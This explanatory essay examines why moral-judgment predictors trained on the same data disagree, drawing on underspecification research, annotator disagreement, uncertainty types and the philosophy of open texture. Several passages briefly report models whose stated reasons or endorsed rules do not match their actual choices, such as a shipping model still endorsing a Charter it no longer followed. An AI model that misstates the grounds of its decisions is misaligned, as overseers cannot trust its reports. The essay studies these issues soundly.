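# When moral predictors disagree: underspecified models or open moral concepts

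## What is in question when trained moral predictors disagree?

A moral predictor is a model that predicts the moral verdict people would give on a described case. Researchers build such models to study how people judge and to check the conduct of other AI systems. Two predictors can match human verdicts equally well on a test and still give opposite verdicts on a new case. The models may have failed to learn something people agree on, or people's own moral concepts may not settle the case, so that there was nothing further to learn.

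Suppose a driverless car's brakes fail while two pedestrians are crossing ahead. The car will kill them if it stays in its lane, but if it swerves, it will hit a barrier and kill its only passenger. Say a developer has trained an ensemble of five predictors, which are models trained on the same examples with only random choices, such as the starting weights, varied. Each predictor matched the human verdict on 460 of 500 test cases (92%). On whether the car should swerve, three output "yes" and two output "no".

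The scores are compatible with this disagreement. Each predictor made 40 errors, but not necessarily the same 40, so any two of the five could differ on as many as 80 test cases. The test may also contain no case like the car's. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere. Underspecification is one possible explanation of the three-to-two split.

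### How a model learns to predict verdicts

Moral predictors are trained on a large set of short descriptions, each with a person's judgment. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, in which training adjusts the model to make each recorded judgment as probable as possible given the description. The developers keep some cases out of training and then count how often the model's output matches the human judgment on them. These held-out cases normally come from the same collection as the training cases, so the score shows how the model does on more cases of that kind. Talat and colleagues, who are critics of the whole enterprise, add that even when the score is very good, the model's outputs at best resemble a poll of the particular people who supplied the judgments, taken at the time they supplied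 them.

The best-known model built for this purpose is Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of held-out cases, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general language model without this training. When trained on only 0.1% of the examples, Delphi reached 86.9%, so a thousand times more data added about six points. This suggests that much of the test consists of cases that a model can learn to label correctly with little training, and a high average over such cases is weak evidence about a case like the car's.

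General-purpose language models are now the other main kind. They need no dedicated training on moral verdicts; a user describes the case and asks. The wording of the request determines what the output predicts. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave language models cases about whether to report a wrongdoer who might be a stranger or someone close, and asked separately what was morally right, what people would do and what the model itself would decide. None of these is quite the question of what verdict people would give, and a language model works as a moral predictor only when it is prompted for that verdict. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report that larger models come close to average human preferences in the Moral Machine, a very large online experiment on dilemmas like the car's, but tend to give nearly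 all-or-nothing answers where the human responses are graded.

Graded responses also raise a problem for training, because a developer has to turn people's answers into something a model can learn from. Suppose 55 of 100 people say the car should swerve. This is a hard case, because the vote share for swerving, 55%, is far from unanimous. The common method, as *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes it, is to take a majority vote and code it as 1 or 0. This produces a majority label (usually called a hard label in the technical literature). The car case gets a 1, the same as a case in which 99 of 100 people favor swerving. A soft label keeps the proportion, here 0.55. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), soft labels can therefore preserve valid disagreement, and they have also improved predictive performance in several settings.

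Most datasets have far fewer than a hundred answers per case, which makes the majority label less reliable. If 55% of a population favours swerving and the developer asks five people at random, most of the five will oppose swerving about 41% of the time. If 95% favour it, this happens about once in nine hundred samples. Majority labels on hard cases therefore depend partly on who happened to be asked, and the model has no information that distinguishes these labels from the reliable ones.

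Developers sometimes have vote shares available but don't use them. One of the collections behind the first version of Delphi has two parts. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), one part consists of anecdotes from an online forum whose members voted on who was in the wrong, so each anecdote comes with a distribution of judgments. Delphi's developers trained on the other part, which consists of pairs of actions from which annotators picked the less ethical. Training on vote shares as soft labels may have limited benefits, though. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, found that soft labels changed where a model's predictions matched the annotators more than how closely they matched overall. The models ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones.

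### Four possible sources of the split

Suppose first that 96 of 100 people would tell the car to swerve. Then two of the five predictors are wrong about what people would say, and the fault lies in their training. Delphi is an example of such a failure and of how developers can repair it. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, assumed that every group has every right, and counted each denial as an error. Delphi erred on 1.3% of these prompts, most often about poor and homeless people. The team then collected queries that Delphi's public demonstration had got wrong, obtained human judgments on a selection of them, and trained an improved model on the enlarged data, which lowered the error rate to 0.7%. Some of the original errors may have come from the wording, since "poor people have the right to own property" can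 be read as a description of how things are. When the prompts said "should have" instead, the original model erred on only 0.2%. Still, the team knew which answers it wanted, and well-chosen data moved the model closer to them.

In the remaining possibilities, people really do give different answers. One is that individuals answer inconsistently. The same person says "swerve" on Monday and "stay" on Thursday because of inattention, tiredness or a passing mood. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. An old family of statistical methods treats all disagreement this way. These methods assume that every case has one true label and every annotator has an error rate, and they try to infer the true label from the error-prone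 answers. Talat and colleagues recall the contest in which many people guessed the weight of an ox and the average was very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality in the same way. Even without accepting that claim, the comparison has limits, because averaging works when answers vary randomly around a stable value, and a vote share alone does not show that they do.

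People may instead hold settled but opposed views. Fifty-five of the hundred would say "swerve" every time they were asked, and the other 45 would say "stay". Xu and Jurgens distinguish such systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it cannot, and they cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background does. A developer who finds such a division has to choose whose verdicts the model should predict, or have it report the division. Better training cannot settle this choice, because it is a decision about the model's purpose.

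Finally, the concept itself may leave the case open. Perhaps nothing in the way people use "should" settles what a car ought to do when it must kill either its passenger or two strangers. Philosophers use the term open texture for the possibility that even a carefully defined concept will meet a case its established use does not settle. Text annotation offers a simpler example. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) observes that in a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", an annotator can mark "Berlin" as a location or as an organisation. Two annotators may choose differently, although both know what Berlin is and what the sentence means, because the instructions have no rule for a city name that stands for a government. Whoever writes the instructions can add one. With a moral concept, it is much less clear who could add the rule, or whether the people who then followed it would still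 be giving their own verdict.

### Why the vote share does not tell them apart

Erratic answers, opposed views and an open concept can all produce the same 55 to 45 split. In one hypothetical population, every person has a 55% chance of saying "swerve" each time they are asked. In another, 55 people are firmly for swerving and 45 are firmly against. In a third, everyone finds that the concept doesn't settle the question, but the survey offers only two buttons, so each person presses one. If a researcher asks each person once, the three tallies look alike, and so do the soft labels made from them.

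Asking the same people again separates the first two populations, because erratic respondents will change their answers and convinced ones will not. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) discusses repeated questioning as a way to tell random error from subjectivity, and reports that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics measured whether annotators agreed with themselves. Repetition helps less with the third population, since people who face an open question might give a different answer each time and look erratic, or settle on one answer and look convinced.

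Surveys that try to sort disagreements by cause run into the same difficulty. For a collection of tweets used in a shared task on learning from disagreement, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) attributes less than 1% of the disagreement to careless annotators, around 15% to missing information, 20% to ambiguous text and over 65% to subjectivity. This is strong evidence against treating disagreement as sloppiness, at least for that dataset. But "subjectivity" covers both annotators with a firm opinion and annotators without one who had to pick an answer, so the largest category does not distinguish opposed views from an open concept.

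Missing information can be mistaken for any of the other causes of disagreement. The description of the car case does not mention whether the pedestrians were crossing against a red light. Some respondents will assume that they were and others that they were not, and their answers may differ for that reason alone. Harvey and colleagues class such cases as a separate problem, in which the material contains too little information to determine an answer. A fuller description solves this problem. If the vote share moves from 55% to 90% once the text mentions the light, most of the disagreement was about the facts of the case.

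Mistaking one source of disagreement for another has practical consequences. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated every low-agreement answer as an error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although such widespread disagreement was more likely due to unclear instructions or unanswerable items. They suggest addressing subjectivity by improving the instructions and refining the categories, but this also needs care when the aim is to predict moral verdicts. Annotators instructed to count lives will certainly agree, but they will be applying that rule instead of giving the verdicts the model was supposed to predict.

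If people agree on a case but the models have failed to learn their answer, the developer should gather more or different examples and train again, and can expect the five predictors to converge on that answer. If people disagree, more training helps the predictors estimate the division more exactly. When 55% of people say "yes", five perfectly informed predictors would all report 55%. A developer who kept adding data in the hope of a unanimous and confident "yes" would be training the models to misreport what people think. Both conditions can also occur together, as when people split 80 to 20 on a case and the models have learned neither the split nor which side is larger.

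### Two kinds of uncertainty

Machine learning researchers describe this contrast as one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give an example of each in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatoric, because further study of the coin does not reduce it. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would resolve it. The paper also quotes the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that estimate for lack of data.

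For a moral predictor, aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in people's answers that remains even when the exact vote share for a case is known. If 55% would say "swerve", the next person's answer is still almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn about how people judge, including the vote share itself. The three-to-two split over the car could involve either. Suppose the five predictors put the vote share for swerving at 53, 52, 51, 49 and 48%. These estimates nearly agree, and the split appears only because the developer rounds each one to a yes or a no. If the estimates were instead 95, 92, 90, 10 and 6%, at least some of the models would be badly wrong about how people judge. Even models that closely agree can be wrong, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

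The common textbook claim that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty needs qualifying on both counts. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that some ignorance remains however much data of the same kind is added. In his simplest construction, all the training examples come from one region and carry no information about the region the question concerns. More examples from the first region do not reduce the uncertainty, but a single example from the second removes it entirely. A predictor trained only on judgments about manners and friendship may be in much the same position when the question concerns a car with failed brakes, so it matters what kind of data a developer has added as well as how much.

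*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) notes that people's answers vary partly with the guidelines they receive, so changing the guidelines can reduce variation that is usually described as aleatoric, or irreducible. A fuller description of the case can do the same, as with the red light. The 55% describes how a particular group of people answered a question worded in a particular way. A developer could know this figure exactly and still not know whether the respondents were careless, convinced or unsure, let alone what the car ought to do.

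## How can training leave a model's moral judgments unfixed?

The exact definition of underspecification comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It starts from a predictor *f*, which takes an input such as the description of a case and outputs a label. The risk of *f* is its average penalty on cases drawn from the training distribution P, meaning cases of the kind the training data contain:

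R_P(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here X is the description, Y is the recorded label and ℓ is the penalty for outputting *f*(X) when the label is Y. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 for a match, the risk is the error rate, which was 8% for each of the five predictors in the car example. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar, near-minimal risk on P. In the paper, F* is the set of these predictors. A large F* is a problem only if its members generalise differently to cases from some other distribution. A procedure that selects only by risk on P may return any of them.

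The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine the difference between β and 1/D, but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 1.2 with one infectious day, so both pairs fit the early counts equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second. The forecast a researcher gets depends on where the fitting procedure happens to start.

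### Changing only the random seed

Nobody can write down F* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. In most of their experiments, they trained the same model several times and changed only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. They confirmed that the copies scored almost equally on held-out data, then ran stress tests, which probe behavior the ordinary test does not cover. A stress test might compare accuracy across subgroups or use photographs with simulated snow. A contrastive stress test changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. If copies with similar held-out scores differ widely on a stress test, training has not fixed the behavior being tested.

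One of these experiments used BERT, then a popular language model. The team trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 predictors tracked human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured whether each predictor rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and by how much, for many professions. This gap closely followed the real share of women in each profession for some predictors (a correlation of 0.7) and much less closely for others (0.3). A predictor's ordinary test score was a poor guide to where it would fall in that range.

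Later researchers found the same pattern in models that are closer to moral predictors. A reward model predicts which of several responses people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. For *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. Their accuracies on ordinary test data typically differed by no more than about a percentage point. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful replies. Some of these choices were presumably between responses of nearly equal quality. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, so if the five predictors in the car example share a base model, their three-to-two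 split may understate how much the training data leave undetermined. Even so, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models built on one base and trained on the same data gave substantially different scores to the same responses.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the cause. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, then fine-tuned each on a new task about angles. The fine-tuning examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. On new questions that also kept the two groups separate, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed them, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had finished pretraining with nearly equal losses. Yang and Park then copied a good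 model's internal representation of the cities into two poor ones, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Copying the good model's outputs instead left their accuracy at about 7%. The models had encoded the same cities differently, and this was hard to detect from their ordinary outputs. The setting is artificial, but transferring representations also worked in two small language models.

It is less clear whether larger models have the same problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word-by-word predictions of models trained with different seeds grow more alike again late in training if the models are large enough, while those of small models never do. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models of up to three billion parameters, small by current standards, still disagreed when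 choosing among unfamiliar responses. Both results can be true, since models may converge on ordinary text and still disagree on unusual cases.

### Failures that every copy shares

Sometimes the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues recall a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in those data, so the predictor with the lowest expected loss had to use it. The same could happen to a moral predictor trained on a forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, if people who lose the vote go back and add "Edit: I've apologised to her." A predictor that treats the apology as a sign of guilt will score better on held-out anecdotes from the forum than one that ignores it, and every copy trained on those data will learn to do so.

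The paper calls this a structural failure. Retraining with new seeds doesn't expose it, because the retrained models all make the same mistakes. In an example from Eisenstein and colleagues, all the reward models in an ensemble gave high scores to a long-winded reply that did not answer the user.

Copies can also agree when the data favour no rule over another. If two rules are equally successful but one depends on words that are easier to learn, training may produce that one every time. To make models differ, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several at once and added a penalty whenever two of them were sensitive to the same small changes in the input. A second penalty kept the models to variations that occur in natural data. On questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave the same answers to most questions but relied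 on different parts of the image.

The paper also defines a degree of underspecification. Among all the models that a given architecture can express, it considers the largest subset whose members fit the training and validation data but almost always contradict one another on other data. The degree of underspecification is the volume of this subset divided by the volume of the whole set. Nobody can compute that ratio for a realistic network, so the number of different models a researcher manages to train serves as an indication. These models are all accurate on the test data, so the developer needs something more to identify the right one, such as cases of another kind or knowledge of which features matter.

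Teney and colleagues define the underspecification gap as the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information a model needs to perform "as desired". Everyone knows that the label refers to the bird in their example of birds photographed against natural backgrounds, but people may not agree on what the label for a moral concept refers to.

### Harm and broken promises

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training cases. In half of them, someone hurts another person by breaking a promise, and annotators label the act wrong. The other half involve neither harm nor a broken promise, and annotators label them fine. One trained copy of the model learns the rule "wrong if someone is harmed", and another learns "wrong if someone breaks a promise". Both score 100% on the training cases and on held-out cases of the same kind. Their labels differ only when an act involves harm or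 a broken promise but not both. For example, a woman promises to water her neighbor's plants but doesn't. Somebody else happens to water them, so the plants are fine, and the neighbor never finds out. The harm rule labels her act fine, while the promise rule labels it wrong.

As in Young's construction, more data of the same kind cannot help, and a line of probability theory shows why:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(labels | promise rule) / P(labels | harm rule)

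The two rules predict the same label for every training case, so the fraction equals 1, and it would still equal 1 after ten million such cases. Suppose people share a rule but annotators make mistakes 5% of the time. If the developer adds one case like the plants and the annotator labels it "wrong", the fraction becomes 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1 in favor of the promise rule. A second such label makes it 361 to 1. Two examples can therefore settle the choice between these two rules, though some other rules will always fit the labels too. Philosophers have made the same point about people who follow rules.

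Until training includes examples that separate two motives, the model's existing tendencies determine which one it follows. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with a language model that assigns ships to trade routes. They first trained one version on documents about dispatchers who follow a rulebook, the Charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both versions then learned from 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit favored the same ship. When the two conflicted, the Charter-trained version followed the Charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained version chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the last stage of training, replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with conflicts resolved in favor of the opposing motive. Adherence to the Charter fell from 90% to 13% in the first version,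 and the choice of profit fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The 164 examples largely undid the effect of 190 million tokens of earlier documents.

The developer has to ask people about the plants to find out what kind of gap the case reveals. If 95 of 100 say the woman acted wrongly, the copy with the harm rule missed something determinate about how people judge, and training it on a few similar cases should fix the fault.

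If the hundred people split 52 to 48, there was no agreed verdict for the data to leave out, and more cases like this one could only teach a predictor the split. That would still be an improvement, because one copy implied that everybody objects and the other that nobody does, and both were wrong. The calculation above would mislead here because it assumed that people share a rule and occasionally slip in applying it. With 52 labels of "wrong" and 48 of "fine", the surplus of four gives odds of 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1, for the promise rule. A learner built on that assumption would become almost certain of a verdict that nearly half the respondents reject. Contested labels may also increase the number of models that fit the data equally well.

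A hundred respondents are enough to tell 52% from 95%, because the margin of error on 52% is about ten percentage points. That margin is much too wide to show which side of a 52% split is larger.

There is some evidence on how people would answer. The legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that people see "a special moral harm in breaking a promise", separate from the loss it causes. In one of Wilkinson-Ryan's studies, participants set higher damages when a contractor broke a contract to earn more elsewhere than when the contractor did so to avoid a loss from events beyond anyone's control. Another suggested that people react more negatively to harm from a broken contract than to identical harm from negligence. These findings count against a rule based only on harm. But someone lost something in these cases, so the studies don't show how people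 would judge the plants.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A developer might hope to skip the extra cases by asking a language model for its reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons that people and models give. They took 100 items from each of five areas of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. Three people and seven language models judged each item. In three of the areas, the people and models also chose their reasons from fixed lists. The list for everyday wrongs had ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect.

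The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. People and models agreed far less on the principles behind their judgments. Overlap here is the number of principles two judges share divided by the number that either chose, so someone who picks harm and promises overlaps by a third with someone who picks harm and respect. The average overlap between people and models was 0.35 on everyday wrongs and 0.24 on items about duties and excuses. On the duty items, people chose promise-keeping most often (27% of their choices), while the models chose it much less and chose harm, respect and justice more. One item asks whether "I stole this car" excuses a driver from paying cash at a toll booth. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked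 it as irrelevant to the duty, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

The low overlaps are less striking when compared with the human ones. Two annotators overlapped by only 0.42 on everyday wrongs and 0.27 on duties, so people who agree on a verdict also differ about the grounds. The consistent shift away from promises is stronger evidence, although it rests on a pool of five annotators with a broadly Central European background. The study also did not test whether the shift leads to different verdicts when a broken promise does no harm. The authors treat the stated grounds as descriptions of what the models output and draw no conclusion about what caused the verdicts.

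Other researchers have measured how much a model's explanations reveal about its later choices. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), an observer, itself a language model, sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one, with and without the model's explanation. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

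gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who improves from 70% to 79% accuracy has removed 9 of 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across seven datasets, most of them about matters such as medical diagnosis or income, each of 18 models had a gain between 11% and 37%. The average gain on dilemmas from the Moral Machine was only 6%, the lowest of the seven datasets. In one of these dilemmas, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women were exchanged.

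The grounds a model states for its choices do carry some information. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two models to choose between apartments, refrigerators and other goods according to random weights that the training examples never stated. The models' reports of how much each feature counted correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they actually used, and at about 0.75 after training in accurate reporting. These choices were not moral judgments, however. In the shipping experiment of Baines and colleagues, the model whose adherence to the Charter had fallen to 13% still endorsed it in conversation about as often as the model that followed it.

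A predictor's verdict on a changed case is better evidence of the rule it follows than its explanation of the original case. A developer can write two versions of the plant story, one in which the neighbor comes home to dead plants and one in which the plants are thriving. If the verdict changes from "wrong" to "fine", it depended on the harm, even if the predictor's explanation mentioned only the promise.

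## When is a moral concept itself open?

If people split 52 to 48 over the woman who failed to water her neighbor's plants, perhaps the way they use the word "wrong" doesn't settle such a case. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this possibility in 1945 for ordinary words such as "cat" and "gold", while arguing against the doctrine that a statement's meaning is the method of checking whether it is true. "There is a cat next door" seems easy to check by looking at the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. But suppose it then grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat with strange properties, or a new species? Waismann thought there was no answer to discover, because people set a concept's limits only where they happen to need them.

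Even a chemist's definition of "gold" by its spectrum can leave cases unsettled. Waismann imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. A more careful definition could settle that case, but somebody could then imagine another. Waismann's German phrase for this meant "porosity of concepts", and the English philosopher William Kneale suggested "open texture" instead (Ogleznev, 2022, *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*).

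Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*. The object only has to be possible, so a word can have open texture before anyone encounters such an object. The definition also supposes that all the other facts are known, so further investigation of the giant cat would not settle whether it is a cat.

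Shapiro and Roberts suggest that open texture often appears when something people took for granted stops being true. Their example, from a dictionary of philosophy, is "mother". Adoption and step-parents aside, people could assume that one woman produced the egg, carried the foetus and raised the child. Reproductive technology made it possible for these to be different women, and the old use of the word doesn't determine which of them is the real mother. People can choose one, let the word take on several meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

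### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a similar idea to rules. Suppose a rule forbids vehicles in a public park. It clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. As Schauer (2008) recounts, Hart distinguished a rule's core from its penumbra, the hard cases at its edge. A judge cannot deduce the answer to a penumbral case from the rule and has to decide it with some view of what the rule ought to achieve. Hart first gave the example in a 1957 lecture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this open texture and credited Waismann in an endnote.

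Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann did not mean the same thing by "open texture". On this reading, Waismann was describing concepts and attacking a theory of meaning, while Hart was describing something closer to ordinary vagueness in law. The English translation encouraged the confusion by dropping the words "of concepts". Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, had earlier argued that the difference is one of degree. Waismann needed bizarre examples because a fuller description could have settled ordinary ones, but he also used the word "intelligent", for which nobody can list in advance all the behavior that would count. Zeifert adds that Waismann starts with a strange thing and asks what to call it, while Hart starts with a word in a rule and asks what it covers. When we start from the word, as Hart does, a small change to a familiar thing is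 enough to raise a doubt.

Moral predictors work in Hart's direction, since the developer supplies the word, say "wrong", and the predictor has to determine whether it applies to the case. Most hard cases are also easy to imagine and describe, which makes them more like bicycles than giant cats. They can still meet Shapiro and Roberts's definition, which does not require a case to be bizarre.

Hart's contemporary Lon Fuller thought the emphasis on words was a mistake. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined citizens who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is not clear that the rule forbids it. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket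 and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. A judge who understood the law's purpose might well fine only the second man, although only the first was asleep. Similarly, a moral word can clearly apply to an act without settling whether the act is wrong. Telling a friend that nothing is planned for her birthday, when twenty guests are hiding in the kitchen, is clearly a lie, but few people would call it wrong.

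Courts can also close a gap. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) explains that in Hart's system, past decisions show how to resolve later disputes on the same issue, so the law gradually fills in the meaning of its terms. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), legislators sometimes leave gaps on purpose, using words like "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" to give courts discretion. Several of these are moral words, but outside the law no court has the authority to decide for everyone what is fair.

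### Four kinds of doubt about "consent"

Open texture is easy to confuse with other reasons for doubt, such as vagueness. Suppose a patient coming round from an anaesthetic agrees to join a drug trial. One minute after waking she is too confused to consent, and by the next day she can, but no particular minute seems to mark the change. A hospital can deal with this vagueness by requiring a wait of, say, 24 hours. If a researcher asked people about patients who agreed after one hour, two hours and so on, the share who said the patient had consented would probably rise gradually.

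Ambiguity is different from openness. "She consented" can mean that she signed the form or that she was willing. If she signed only because her brother threatened her, one person may say that she consented and another that she didn't, and they may not actually disagree. If asked separately whether she signed and whether she was willing, people should answer both questions almost unanimously.

We may also not know a relevant fact, as with the traffic light in the car case. If nobody remembers whether the doctor explained the risks, a recording of the conversation would settle that.

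Suppose an actor signed a release in 1995 allowing a studio to use recordings of her voice however it liked, and the studio has since used them to train a program that speaks new sentences in her voice. Did she consent to that? Suppose also that everyone agrees on the wording of the release and on what she was thinking in 1995, which did not include synthetic speech. No missing fact would settle the question, and it isn't a matter of degree. Until recently, permission to use a recording was permission to use words the speaker had said, much as bearing a child once went with being its genetic mother, so the established use of "consent" may not settle whether she consented.

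Some people will say that "however it liked" obviously covers the program, and others that it obviously doesn't. A case can therefore pass all these tests because people hold opposed views. *Metis AI* (2026) uses "normative open texture" for rules and values that are vague, evolving or "essentially contested". The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the last phrase for concepts such as justice and fairness, whose correct application people permanently and legitimately dispute. Contested concepts are better kept separate here, because people who disagree about whether inherited wealth is fair may each regard it as a clear case, while people facing an open case can recognise that they are deciding how to use the word.

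Open texture is harder to separate from vagueness than Waismann suggested. He said that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, and described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, concedes that the standard definition of open texture may also fit borderline cases of vague words, at least on some theories of vagueness. Shapiro distinguishes the two by saying that cases of open texture typically come "out of the blue" rather than from a gradual series. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) raises another problem, that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Someone who sees a cat grow to a gigantic size may doubt both whether "cat" is still the right word and whether the animal was ever a cat, but only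 the first doubt concerns open texture.

### Does the idea extend to moral concepts?

Waismann was writing about empirical concepts, which people apply on the basis of observation. His idea extends most easily to the moral concepts that the philosopher Bernard Williams called thick, such as "cruel". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that a thick concept guides action, but its correct use also depends on how the world is. Whether an act is cruel, for example, depends partly on whether somebody suffers. If the concept of suffering does not settle whether a simulated animal can suffer, then the concept of cruelty may not settle whether someone can be cruel to it.

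Philosophers have discussed this extension for decades, and Brennan wrote a book on it, *Open-texture of Moral Concepts* (1977). Julius Kovesi based a theory of moral reasoning on it. According to *Kovesi's Moral Point of View*, he held that people form a concept for a purpose, and that the purpose determines what falls under it. In the actor's case, we would ask why people need a concept of consent. If the purpose is to give them control over what others do with their bodies, work and voices, the studio probably did not have her consent. This is close to Fuller's view of the park, and it leaves fewer cases open than reading the words alone. But a dissertation, *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982), objects that Kovesi's theory relies too heavily on moral similarity and gives no concrete help in solving ethical problems. People who disagree about the studio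 may disagree about which earlier cases it resembles.

A broader argument, for a view called moral indefinability, starts from the origins of moral judgment. Evolution gave people intuitive reactions to the situations their ancestors faced, under selection pressures that sometimes conflicted. There is little reason to expect principles built from those reactions to give consistent answers about very unfamiliar situations. For example, most people think killing a child is terrible and choosing not to have one is fine. Many also think human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened because everyone chose not to have children. On this view, no theory can give acceptable answers to every such dilemma while also being as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as people would like. Defenders of the view argue that defining the right answer as whatever people would accept after long reflection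 doesn't solve the problem, because there are many ways to idealise a person, with no obvious reason to prefer one, and they could lead to very different moral beliefs.

The extinction example is a conflict between principles, which Shapiro distinguishes from open texture. People long believed that a whole is larger than its part, and that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. These principles contradict each other for infinite collections. Every whole number can be paired with its double, even though the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers. Established use therefore supports two answers, rather than none as in a case of open texture. Mathematicians eventually kept the pairing principle and gave up the other.

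The case of the car with failed brakes looks more like a conflict between principles than a gap. People have learned that it is better for fewer people to die, and also that a driver should protect a passenger. A developer won't find a single verdict in people's use of "should" whether there is a conflict or a gap, but a conflict helps explain why individuals could hold firm and opposite views, since each may give more weight to a different principle.

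The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a related conclusion in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, which describes three unattractive ways to build moral principles into a machine. If the developer fixes the meaning of every term, the machine applies its principles too mechanically, like the robot in the film *I, Robot* that rescues a man from a car crash instead of a child because the child's chance of survival is slightly lower. If the developer lets the machine interpret terms like "harm", it may exploit loopholes, as when the robots in the same film try to imprison humanity for its own protection. If the machine learns the meanings from human behavior, it may learn people's failings too. Arvan's explanation is that people don't treat the meanings of moral terms as strictly fixed. They imagine possible pasts and futures, then negotiate and renegotiate what their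 principles require.

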